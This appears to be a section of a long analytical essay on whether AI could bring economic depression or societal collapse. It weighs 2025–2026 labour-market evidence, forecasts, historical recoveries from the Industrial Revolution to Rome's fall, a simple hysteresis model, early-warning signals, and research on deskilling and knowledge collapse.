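Other researchers have found little sign that AI is affecting the labour market. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale compared how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing slightly faster than in those earlier periods, but the trend had begun before ChatGPT. This method would detect a large shift of workers between occupations but would barely show a problem confined to people in their early twenties.

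In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but their earnings and hours did not change measurably, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 2 per cent. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, and mainly show what happened to people who already had jobs. If employers respond to AI by not replacing people who leave, the Danish and Stanford results could both be right.

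In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler offer remote work as a rival explanation for weak junior hiring. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so companies whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less training. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that the link between AI and weak junior hiring shrank considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data, but it is unclear whose data are more accurate.

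AI therefore probably explains some of the gap for young workers, though nobody knows how much. None of these studies found the broad job losses needed for a depression.

### Has the Citrini scenario come true?

The fictional memo by CitriniResearch included figures for share prices and job openings in October 2026 that we can now check.

The share prices were nearly right. The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,822.72 on 6 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). It ended the month about 3 per cent lower, after a sell-off that hit technology companies hardest, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.8% as Tech Leads Broad Market Sell-Off* (2026). The job figure was badly wrong, since US openings rose to 7.7 million that month, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

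| October 2026 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Close to 8,000 | 7,823 on 6 October, 7,581 on 30 October |
| Nasdaq | Above 30,000 | Nasdaq 100 at about 31,300 early in the month and 28,400 at the end |
| Job openings | Below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |

The scenario's wrong prediction about jobs matters more than its correct ones. People who expected AI to make everyone richer also expected share prices to rise, so high prices don't favour either side. The main difference was that demand for workers would fall in the scenario, but there were 40 per cent more job openings than in the scenario. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that the increase in October came largely from finance, insurance and professional services, which are among the fields most exposed to AI. Employers dismissed only about 1 per cent of their workers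 that month, close to the lowest rate on record.

Job openings don't always lead to hiring, though. Employers hired no faster in October than in September, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they are less intent on filling. The recession in the scenario also doesn't begin until 2027, so the scenario's most important predictions are still untested.

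In February, Citadel Securities mocked the confidence of people who predict years ahead that jobs will be destroyed, when economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead. November's surprise supports this point, but it should also make us cautious about confident predictions that the labour market will be fine.

### Income, wealth and trust

Even when jobs are plentiful, income can shift from workers to owners, which worries writers on inequality and disempowerment. The labour share of American business output fell to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in official records going back to 1947. In December 2026, Wolfers noted that the owners' share of national income had just reached a record high. But the labour share was above 60 per cent around 2000, and much of the fall happened before ChatGPT. AI may be continuing a trend that globalisation, weaker unions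 and earlier machines started.

Wealth has also become more concentrated. The richest 1 per cent of American households owned nearly 32 per cent of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the most since its data series began in 1989. This is an imperfect warning sign because rich people own most of the shares. Measured concentration therefore rises with AI companies' share prices and would fall after a crash, even if the crash put millions of people out of work.

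In September 2025, 17 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 77 per cent in 1964. Most of that decline came long before AI, and the country's institutions have worked with very low public trust for nearly two decades. In Turchin's political stress index, which multiplies government debt by distrust, the distrust term could rise by only a fifth even if nobody trusted the government. Any large increase in the index would have to come from debt, wages or competition within the elite.

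### What forecasters expect

Economists forecasting the next year do not expect a depression. Forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expect unemployment to average 4.3 per cent in 2027, and the Congressional Budget Office expects 4.5 per cent. But these figures describe the most likely course of the economy, and a forecaster who saw a 5 per cent chance of a crash could give the same figure as one who thought a crash impossible.

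Surveys about more distant or more extreme outcomes ask quite different questions:

| Who answered, and when | The question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2026 | What share of American adults will work or look for work in 2050 if AI advances very rapidly by 2030? | 55 per cent, down from about 62 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5 per cent |
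| Specialists in catastrophic risks, 2022 | How likely is AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100? | 12 per cent |
| Forecasters with excellent records, 2022 | The same question | 2 per cent |

The economists' answer describes a dramatic change that would still be far from collapse. A participation rate of 55 per cent would be the lowest since monthly records began in 1948, though they attributed only about half of the fall to AI. The change would also take more than 20 years, which would give governments time to adjust taxes and benefits.

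None of these questions is about total collapse. A country's economy and government could fail while far fewer than a tenth of the world's people died, and permanent disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. The questions about mass death and extinction cover every cause, including engineered diseases and war, so a collapse that began with lost wages should be less likely than the totals.

The survey answers are also open to doubt because the people who took part in 2022 underestimated AI progress. Both groups gave AI less than a 10 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. They may not have been as wrong about disasters, since faster progress could also bring better medicine and stronger defences.

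A total collapse caused by AI in the next year or two looks very unlikely on this evidence, because it would need mass layoffs that have not begun, followed by a failure of government. The chance over several decades is much harder to judge. A few per cent seems a reasonable guess, but a careful person could defend a figure ten times lower.

Many economists think the risk of severe disruption already justifies action. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel prize winners, signed a four-sentence statement calling on institutions to "act now". According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They listed large-scale job losses among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They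 wrote only that these outcomes "could" happen and gave no probabilities, so the statement is evidence that leading economists take mass displacement seriously, but not that they expect it. The Stanford laboratory that organised the statement also helped fund the payroll study.

### How fast will organisations change?

Much of the disagreement about how likely collapse is concerns how quickly AI's effects will arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But like Citadel Securities, they expect adoption to lag behind, and they argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's very good performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its much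 weaker performance on open-ended work.

The evidence so far fits this view. About half of American workers had used generative AI by 2025, but more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the clearest effect AI may have had on jobs is weak hiring of beginners. If the three are right, governments would probably have years to respond, and most AI shocks would be too slow to cause a collapse.

New companies might break this pattern, because a company founded around AI has no old procedures to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early research suggesting that such start-ups have fewer and more senior staff. If these start-ups took customers from established companies, jobs could disappear quickly even if no established company had adapted. These losses would mostly not show up in the payroll study, because it follows firms that already existed in January 2021 and includes few very small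 ones.

### What should change our minds

Job losses alone would not be a good test, since ordinary recessions cause them too. The more telling sign would be companies shedding experienced workers while their output kept growing. These observations would each count for one side or the other:

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | More worrying if | More reassuring if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which workers lose out | Mainly those aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | The gap spreads to people in their thirties and forties | It closes, or young people find equally good work elsewhere |
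| Employment at ages 25 to 54 | Flat for three or four years | It falls for a year while the economy grows | It stays flat as AI use spreads |
| Dismissals | About 1 per cent of workers a month | They rise sharply in exposed industries | They stay low after companies reorganise around AI |
| Pay after inflation | Down about 0.7 per cent in a year | It keeps falling as output per worker rises | It catches up once inflation slows |
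| Tax revenue | Still heavily dependent on wages | It falls although GDP is rising | Governments replace lost wage taxes in time |

The first four rows concern the economy. Bad news in all of them would make a depression more likely, but it would not show that the state would fail too. The most important signs of state failure are the last row and whether governments can still agree on a budget and carry it out.

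People would also need reliable statistics to notice any of this. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented officials from collecting the data. The shutdown was a brief political dispute in a working country, but a government in serious trouble could lose its labour market data when it needed them most.

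## How did societies come through earlier shocks?

AI has not yet caused any society to break down, so evidence about recovery must come from older shocks. For each, we can ask what failed, how far it fell, how long recovery took and what never came back. The cases range from a long delay in British wage growth, during which the state remained intact, to the loss of writing in Bronze Age Greece.

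### Engels' pause

The best-known case of workers gaining little from new technology is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described crowded cities where factory owners grew rich while their workers lived in misery. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after him and found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830, when many of the famous inventions came into use. But between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent, which closed most of the gap between them.

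In Allen's account, the new technology needed a lot of capital, and capital was scarce. The return on it rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages grew about as fast as output. This supports Citadel Securities' argument that profits eventually flow into investment. But the investment took about two generations to help workers, and it helped because the new mills and railways needed people to run them.

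Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Crafts argues that Allen measured wages by what workers could buy, when the right measure for labour's share of income is the price of what they produced. Suppose each worker in a mill makes twice as much cloth and the price of cloth halves. The mill earns the same money per worker, so an unchanged wage is the same share of its income, but if the price of bread stays the same, the worker can't buy any more of it. With Crafts's correction, the labour share rises from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 per cent. Profits did grow, but at the expense of landlords.

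It is even doubtful that living standards grew slowly. Crafts estimates that output per worker rose by about 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, not 46. Over the same period, real wages rose by 46.5 per cent according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, and by 35 per cent according to Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. *Unreal wages*, the paper by Humphries and Weisdorf, uses payments to workers hired by the year, because estimates based on daily wages require a guess at how many days people worked. If either series is right, the pause in wage growth almost disappears. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these two series to others, but he still concludes that the pause was "shorter and shallower" than economists believed, and that those who want a precedent for AI should look elsewhere.

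Some trades collapsed, though nobody in this dispute claims that the average wage did. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and about 10,000 by 1860. Most of these weavers died before wages caught up, but their grandchildren could find better work.

### Chinese imports and American factory towns

The same split between a recovering economy and its unlucky workers appeared in the United States after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A common estimate is that Chinese competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was less than 2 per cent of all jobs, but the losses fell heavily on particular towns. *The China shock*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found large and lasting harm in the places that made competing goods, although many economists had expected workers to find other jobs or move away fairly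 quickly.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, then looked separately at what happened to the affected places and to their workers. After 2010 the places more than regained their lost employment, although a smaller share of their residents had jobs than before. Almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there. The former factory workers never fully regained their earnings, and most of them kept working and stayed in the same area as it changed. The paper's 2026 version cites studies that found similar earnings losses among workers in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom.

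A "recovery" in economic statistics doesn't necessarily mean that the people who lost their jobs have recovered. If 1,000 factory workers lose good jobs and 1,100 other people later find work in the town's hospitals and warehouses, the town's employment has recovered even if none of the 1,000 has found a comparable job.

American towns hit by Chinese imports recovered because new workers could get a start in other industries. If AI is closing off first jobs, as the Stanford payroll study suggests, it could prevent this kind of recovery.

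### Financial crises and the Great Depression

Financial crises usually do more damage than trade shocks, but countries have recovered from them many times. Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, compared 100 banking crises between 1857 and 2013. Output per person fell by 11.5 per cent on average and took 8.3 years to regain its earlier peak. The median was lower, at 6.5 years, because a few very slow recoveries raise the average. Spain, where a civil war followed the crisis, took 26 years. In 45 per cent of the crises, output fell again before it had recovered.

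Regaining the old peak is an easy test of recovery. If a country would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year and takes eight years to regain its peak, it is still about 15 per cent poorer than it would have been. However, Christina and David Romer, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, studied 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2007 and found that losses after crises varied a lot, were only moderate on average and were often temporary. The disagreement is partly about which crises to count. Reinhart and Rogoff include the 1930s and many poorer countries, while the Romers' period ends just before the 2008 crash.

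Crises also weaken governments. Reinhart and Rogoff (2009), in *The Aftermath of Financial Crises*, found that government debt rose by an average of 86 per cent in real terms after the worst crises since the Second World War. The main cause was usually lost tax revenue rather than the cost of rescuing banks. A government facing an AI shock could lose revenue for longer, since its income from wage taxes might not recover when output did.

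The Great Depression is the clearest case of similar economic damage leading to very different political results. Output per person fell by 28.6 per cent in the United States and took ten years to recover, while in Germany it fell by 17.8 per cent and took seven. Franklin Roosevelt and Adolf Hitler took office within five weeks of each other in 1933, but the United States remained a democracy and Germany became a dictatorship that year.

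Germany had higher unemployment, at about 30 per cent in 1932, but its democracy was also only 14 years old, and many of its judges, officers and officials had never accepted it. From 1930 its chancellors had no majority in parliament and governed by emergency decree, cutting wages and benefits as the slump got worse. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932. Unemployed workers were more likely to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained more among shopkeepers, farmers and others who still had work but feared losing their livelihoods. If AI threatens the livelihoods of many more people than it puts out of work, those who fear losing their work could matter more politically than the unemployed.

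Germany's economy had recovered by the mid-1930s, but its democracy returned only in 1949 in the west and in 1990 in the east. Even in the west, this happened only after Germany lost a war and was occupied by foreign armies that wanted to rebuild democracy there. A country under dictatorship can't count on that kind of rescue if it has no stronger democracies around it.

### Russia after 1991

Russia came closer than either country to a total collapse in peacetime. The Soviet state broke up, the planned economy stopped working, and output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998. Male life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Output returned to its 1990 level around 2007, and male life expectancy around 2011.

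Official figures may exaggerate the fall in output. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argued that Soviet factories had made many goods nobody wanted, and that the figures missed much of the new private trade. The deaths are harder to discount. Heavy drinking caused many of them, and Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had only postponed some of them, but losing several years of life expectancy so quickly is extraordinary for a country at peace.

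Still, essential services did not all fail at once. Most homes kept heating and electricity, even when people couldn't pay. Few families lost their homes, because the state owned most housing and let tenants take it over. Millions of people grew food on garden plots, which supplied about 90 per cent of the country's potatoes. A modern American city would have much less of this protection, because people there rent or have mortgages, and few could feed themselves from a garden.

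Russia never became a lasting democracy. It held competitive elections in the 1990s, although President Boris Yeltsin sent tanks against parliament in 1993. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, moved the country from "partly free" to "not free" at the end of 2004. Because the Soviet Union had been a dictatorship, Russia lost a chance at democracy rather than an established one. Vladimir Putin came to power just as growth returned and got much of the credit for it, as Hitler had in the 1930s. Economic recovery can therefore help make a political loss last.

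### The Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome

The deepest collapses took centuries to undo. The Hittite empire in present-day Turkey and the palace kingdoms of Greece fell within a few decades around 1200 BCE. The Greeks lost Linear B, the script their palace officials used to keep accounts, and had no writing for roughly 400 years.

Writing returned to Greece when the Greeks adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, traders from the coast of present-day Lebanon whose cities had come through the collapse with little damage. The alphabet was easier to learn than Linear B, with about two dozen letters instead of nearly 90 syllable signs, so many more people could learn it. Greece recovered writing because a neighbour had kept it. The same thing happened with Roman law after the fall of the western Roman Empire. The eastern empire survived, and when Italian scholars revived Roman law in the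 eleventh century, they used a collection that an eastern emperor had ordered more than 500 years earlier.

Some losses in the west took much longer to reverse. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height and only tens of thousands by the late sixth century. It did not reach a million again until the 1930s. No single state has governed all the territory of the western empire since.

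*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) argues that collapse often wasn't bad for ordinary people. Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at the University of Cambridge, draws on a database of more than 440 societies. He uses "Goliath" for a large society in which a few people dominate the rest. According to a review of the book in Publishers Weekly, he blames uncontrolled oligarchy for the breakdown of societies throughout history. The Tyee (2025) summarises his view that the periods after collapse were dark ages for kings, priests and warriors, but that life for everyone else was often better. Farmers no longer had to pay the palace or build its monuments. Skeletons also suggest that people in much of western Europe were taller after Rome fell than under the empire, which is usually a sign of better food or less disease.

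The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins has given the best evidence on the other side. Under the Roman empire, even peasants owned well-made pottery and sometimes had tiled roofs. Both became rare in much of the west, and in Britain potters stopped using the wheel for centuries, losses that ordinary people would have noticed.

Both could be right, because skeletons from after a collapse belong to people whose families survived it. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* reports that the population of the Maya valley of Copán fell from about 28,000 in the late eighth century to about 15,000 by 900. If the farmland stayed the same, each remaining person had almost twice as much of it. They may well have eaten better, but that wouldn't show what happened to the other 13,000. Written sources can't settle the question either. Kemp recognises that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in these millennia are missing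 from the historical record, according to Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026).

The milder view of collapse fits farming societies best, because a Greek peasant could keep growing barley after the palace burned down. Even Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse than the ancient ones.

### How often does a crisis end in collapse?

Famous disasters are a biased sample, because crises that societies survived get less attention. The Seshat databank, a large collection of historical data, includes milder cases to correct for this. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, used it to compare 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. FJehn (2024), in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, gives the main figures from a draft of the study. About half the crises involved a civil war, but only about 5 per cent, roughly eight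 cases, ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, and the longest more than 200.

Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) reports much worse outcomes, with 75 per cent of crises ending in revolution or civil war and 60 per cent in the end of the state. These figures seem to come from an earlier and smaller sample in one of Turchin's books. But the end of a state is much less severe than collapse. If a neighbour conquers a kingdom and keeps its towns, courts and tax collectors, the state is gone but most of the society's complexity remains.

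The 5 per cent figure is uncertain. Seshat's entry for Teotihuacan, a huge ancient city in Mexico, marks collapse as absent, but its description mentions the city's eventual collapse. Counting three more such cases would raise the share to between 6 and 7 per cent. The team also dropped 82 of its initial 250 or so crises because too little was known about them. If societies that collapsed left fewer records, the true share is higher.

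Hoyer and colleagues also found that the outcomes of crises were uncorrelated with one another. For example, knowing that a crisis included a civil war did not help much in predicting whether it also included an epidemic. This is evidence against the idea that one failure usually sets off others, as in Bales's polycrisis model, because the worst outcomes should then have occurred together more often. The pattern could be different now that societies are more tightly connected, but the argument for that rests on technology rather than the historical record.

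### Crises turned back by reform

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at four societies that seemed to be heading for disaster and escaped it, at least for a time. Its cases include early Rome, where common citizens protested against debt and military service by walking out of the city and occupying a hill. Over two centuries, the aristocracy gave them land, debt relief and political offices. In the United States before and during the Depression, governments introduced an income tax, labour protections and old-age pensions. Even the banker J. P. Morgan helped President Theodore Roosevelt settle a coal strike in 1902. Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s but made them pay for it, and the researchers concede that this only delayed the crisis until the revolution of 1917.

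Britain is the fourth case. In 1838 the Chartists, a mass movement of workers, demanded six reforms, including votes for all men and a secret ballot. The country had already seen two decades of riots, and some historians think it came as close to revolution as at any time since the seventeenth century. Hoyer and colleagues credit a large part of the elite with choosing reform over repression, beginning with a wider right to vote in 1832.

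That account gives Parliament a little too much credit, since it rejected the Chartists' petitions three times. The researchers also count the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to help the poor, but its workhouses were deliberately unpleasant, and anger at them helped start Chartism. Five of the Chartists' six demands did become law, the last in 1918. Meanwhile, millions of people emigrated, some with government help, and by Allen's figures wages began to catch up around 1840. Rising pay may have calmed Britain as much as reform did. Emigration alone can't explain the calm, because a larger share of Ireland's people left and Ireland had more unrest.

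*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) draws three lessons from these cases: reduce inequality, build a state that can pay for reform, and persuade the elite to give up some privileges early. The advice is sensible, but four successes can't show that it works. We would also need to know how often governments tried reform and failed. For example, Gorbachev's reforms hastened the end of the Soviet Union. The paper's example of failure, fourteenth-century Egypt, is not clear-cut. Its rulers built monuments during a plague, and civil war followed, but their state lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

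Luck also helped. Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable* notes that all four societies had recently gained territory, which gave them resources to share. Threats from abroad also made rulers want a loyal population. The Roman aristocracy needed the people on that hill to fight its wars and grow its food. Elites who could rely on machines for both would have less reason to make concessions, which is the concern behind gradual disempowerment.

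### What carries over to AI

Most of the societies in these cases recovered because people's work became valuable again. Britain's mills needed workers, America's hospitals needed staff, and even the survivors of Copán had land that was worthless without someone to farm it. No past technology could do most human work, so we can't learn from these cases what would happen if one could. Their recovery times are therefore a better guide to an AI bust than to a crash caused by AI that can do most human work.

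Modern societies are better placed in other ways. If US output fell as much as it did after 1929, income per person would drop only to about its level in the early 2000s. That would be enough for everyone if the government could still distribute it. Knowledge is also much harder to lose than when only a few palace clerks could write, though an industrial society would need more than books to rebuild.

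The crisis database stops in the early twentieth century, so it can't tell us whether modern wealth and records outweigh modern dependence on distant suppliers. The project's next phase, described in Seshat's *Exploring Polycrises*, will examine whether industry, global markets and information technology have changed how crises unfold. Until then, the more recent cases deserve more weight than the ancient ones:

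| Case | What failed | How far it fell | Time to recover | What never came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | Wage growth | Labour share down from about 60 to 50 per cent (Allen) or little changed (Crafts) | About 60 years until wages kept up with output | Handloom weaving |
| American factory towns after 2001 | Manufacturing jobs | 2 to 2.4 million jobs nationwide | Ten years or more for the towns | Much of the original workers' earnings |
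| 100 banking crises | Banks and credit | Output per person down 11.5 per cent on average | 8.3 years on average | Growth missed in the meantime |
| United States after 1929 | Banks and employment | Output per person down 28.6 per cent | 10 years | The small federal government of the 1920s |
| Germany after 1929 | Employment and democracy | Output per person down 17.8 per cent | 7 years for output, decades for democracy | The millions of people the Nazis killed |
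| Russia after 1991 | State and planned economy | Output down about 40 per cent, male life expectancy down 6 years | About 17 years for output, 20 for life expectancy | The Soviet Union |
| Greece after 1200 BCE | Palaces and writing | Writing lost entirely | About 400 years for writing | Linear B and the palace kingdoms |
| Western Roman Empire | Government, trade and cities | City of Rome down from perhaps a million people to tens of thousands | About 1,400 years for the city's population | A single state in the west |

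## When does a temporary breakdown become permanent?

A breakdown can last because the stress that caused it never ends, or because society settles into a new state that sustains itself after the stress is gone. In most historical cases, the panic or war ended and people's work eventually became valuable again. After an AI shock, the stress might not end and people's work might not regain its value, because the technology would remain and a new order could use it to defend itself.

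### A model of hysteresis

A short equation shows how a society can stay down after the stress has gone. Let *x* stand for how well its institutions function, where 1 means good order and −1 means ruin. Let *s* stand for the support they get, such as tax revenue and public trust, compared with normal times. Suppose that *x* changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *s* + *x* − *x*³.

The term *x* makes both success and failure self-reinforcing. People are more willing to pay taxes to a government that works, which helps it keep working, and less willing to pay one that doesn't. The term −*x*³ keeps *x* from rising or falling without limit.

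The society starts in equilibrium at *s* = 0 and *x* = 1. If support shrinks slowly, institutions get worse slowly, and at *s* = −0.3, *x* is still 0.79. But once *s* falls past −0.385, *x* drops suddenly to the lower branch, below −1. Restoring *s* to 0 brings *x* back only to −1, where it stays. Support has to rise above +0.385 before *x* jumps to the upper branch again. The society therefore needs much more support to recover than it needed to avoid collapse.

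The length of the shock matters as well as its depth. If *s* falls from 0 to −0.5 all at once, *x* takes about five units of time to fall from 1 to 0. If support returns to 0 before then, the society recovers by itself, but if it returns later, *x* falls to −1. Likewise, the extra support for a recovery only has to last until *x* rises above 0. A temporary foreign occupation, for example, helped West Germany return to democracy.

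This equation only illustrates hysteresis. Nobody has estimated *s* or *x* for a real country, and the threshold of 0.385 comes from the formula rather than historical data.

### Warning signs

The same equation shows why there might be a warning. When a small shock pushes *x* slightly off balance, it returns more and more slowly as the threshold gets closer:

| Support (*s*) | Functioning (*x*) | Recovery time after a small shock | Correlation between one reading and the next |
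|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Normal | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 1.5 times as long | 0.3 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 2.3 times as long | 0.4 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 10.5 times as long | 0.8 |

Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a threshold. Each disturbance lasts longer, so each year looks more like the last, and disturbances pile up, so the swings get larger. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that these signs could warn of such thresholds in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

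Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for signs of declining resilience in farming societies of the American Southwest between about 500 and 1300. They couldn't measure how people felt about their society, so they used tree rings to count the trees felled for building each year. Construction broke off five times, and before four of these breaks the correlation between one year's count and the next had been rising for decades. They estimated the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at about 0.4 per cent. Poor harvests alone could not explain the breaks, because people had often come through bad years without changing their way of life.

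The exception was the last break, which ended with the whole remaining farming population leaving the Four Corners region. The data for those decades show no clear trend, perhaps because the period was too short. The method therefore gave no clear warning of the most final of the five changes.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) uses different evidence to compare Mesa Verde, which emptied during that exodus, with the Zuni region further south. The Zuni also changed dramatically, moving within a generation from scattered houses into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms, but they stayed in their region. Settlement sizes became more uneven before both changes. In Mesa Verde alone, public buildings also became more varied in size, which suggests that people there no longer agreed on how to run their communities. Perhaps 25,000 people left,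 and neither they nor their descendants returned to live there year-round, although farming was still possible. In these two cases, the state of the institutions was a better guide than settlement sizes to whether people would manage the change.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that had applied warning signs to real data. About 68 per cent reported success, 3 per cent reported failure, and the rest had mixed or unclear results. The success rate may be inflated, because most researchers already knew that a sudden change had happened when they looked for signs of it, and journals prefer positive results. Only 12 per cent of the papers came from the social sciences.

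The usual warning signs do not always appear before a collapse. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, found no critical slowing down in five American and European share indices before market crashes, although prices did become more variable. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that even fairly simple ecological models can collapse without showing these signs.

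Warning signs would be especially hard to use in an AI shock because they work best when a system approaches its threshold gradually. Dakos and colleagues also describe "rate-induced tipping", in which conditions change too fast for a system to keep up, which is very close to the definition of an AI shock. This kind of tipping may give some warning too, but researchers would have little time to collect data. Global Tipping Points (2023) recommends reliable, frequent measurements, preferably going back at least 30 years, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Warning signs might help researchers identify which of several countries is most fragile, but a government is unlikely to be able to use them to predict how many months remain before it reaches the threshold.

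### A cause that does not fade

Hysteresis describes what happens after the stress ends, but AI may keep replacing workers indefinitely. In the equation, *s* would then stay at, say, −0.5, and *x* would stay low even if the society had no hysteresis. Waiting would not help, and the government would need a new source of support, such as taxes on machines instead of wages.

A technology can last without causing lasting poverty. British wages eventually recovered even though the power loom stayed in use. AI's continued use is therefore a reason to expect a permanent breakdown only if AI also leaves people with little valuable work to do.

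When *s* was falling, strikes used to push it back up by forcing employers and governments to improve conditions. Gradual disempowerment would also deprive people of this means of repair.

The forces that sustain a good social order can also sustain a bad one. Scheffer and his co-authors on the Pueblo study point out that elites defend arrangements that benefit them, and that people dislike abandoning things they have invested a lot in. People also tend to adopt their neighbours' opinions. If most believe that protest is hopeless, even those who disagree may stay at home.

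### Deskilling and knowledge collapse

People who hand a task to AI may forget how to do it. If the AI then fails, nobody can take over. If it keeps working, people may understand too little to correct it or take back control.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that in earlier technological revolutions people lost skills because the jobs that used them disappeared. AI may also weaken the skills of people who keep their jobs. The most worrying evidence comes from Polish hospitals that introduced an AI assistant for colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of examinations done without AI before the assistant arrived, and in 22 per cent of those done without it a few months afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed as well.

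It is unclear whether such losses last. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues reviewed the evidence on reasoning in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) and found short-term effects but no proof of a persistent decline. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 adults to write essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a chatbot were worse at quoting what they had just written and showed weaker connections between brain regions during the task. Only 18 participants returned for a session in which they switched methods, and the experiment could not establish permanent damage.

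Surveys have linked AI use to less critical thinking. *Brainrot* (2026) describes one by Michael Gerlich with more than 600 participants. But the link may simply exist because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Drivers, for example, rarely need to know how to shoe a horse. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that the danger comes from handing over judgement without a plan for keeping people responsible. On this view, a hospital could let AI read most of its scans as long as some doctors still practised enough to check the results.

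A society could also stop producing knowledge even though each person made sensible choices. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and also learns something general that can help other doctors. If AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to study the case and adds less to what the profession knows. General knowledge goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, further study becomes less useful, and people study even less.

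The model can therefore have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As AI becomes more accurate, a society needs more general knowledge to avoid eventually losing it all. Beyond a certain accuracy, it ends up with none, however much it starts with.

An invented example shows how this could turn a temporary breakdown into a permanent one. A profession has 100 units of knowledge. Each year a tenth of the stock goes out of date, and members add 10 units if they think study is worthwhile. Without AI, they study as long as the stock is above 20. With very accurate AI, they study only if it is above 60. The higher threshold makes no difference in normal times, because the stock stays at 100 either way.

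Then a breakdown closes the universities for a while, and the stock of knowledge falls to 50 units. The profession without AI goes back to studying and has 94 units after 20 years, but the profession with AI never resumes studying, and its knowledge shrinks towards zero. If the government banned the AI after five years, when about 30 units were left, the stock would be back above 60 within six years and the ban could end. After nine years the stock would be below 20, and a ban would come too late.

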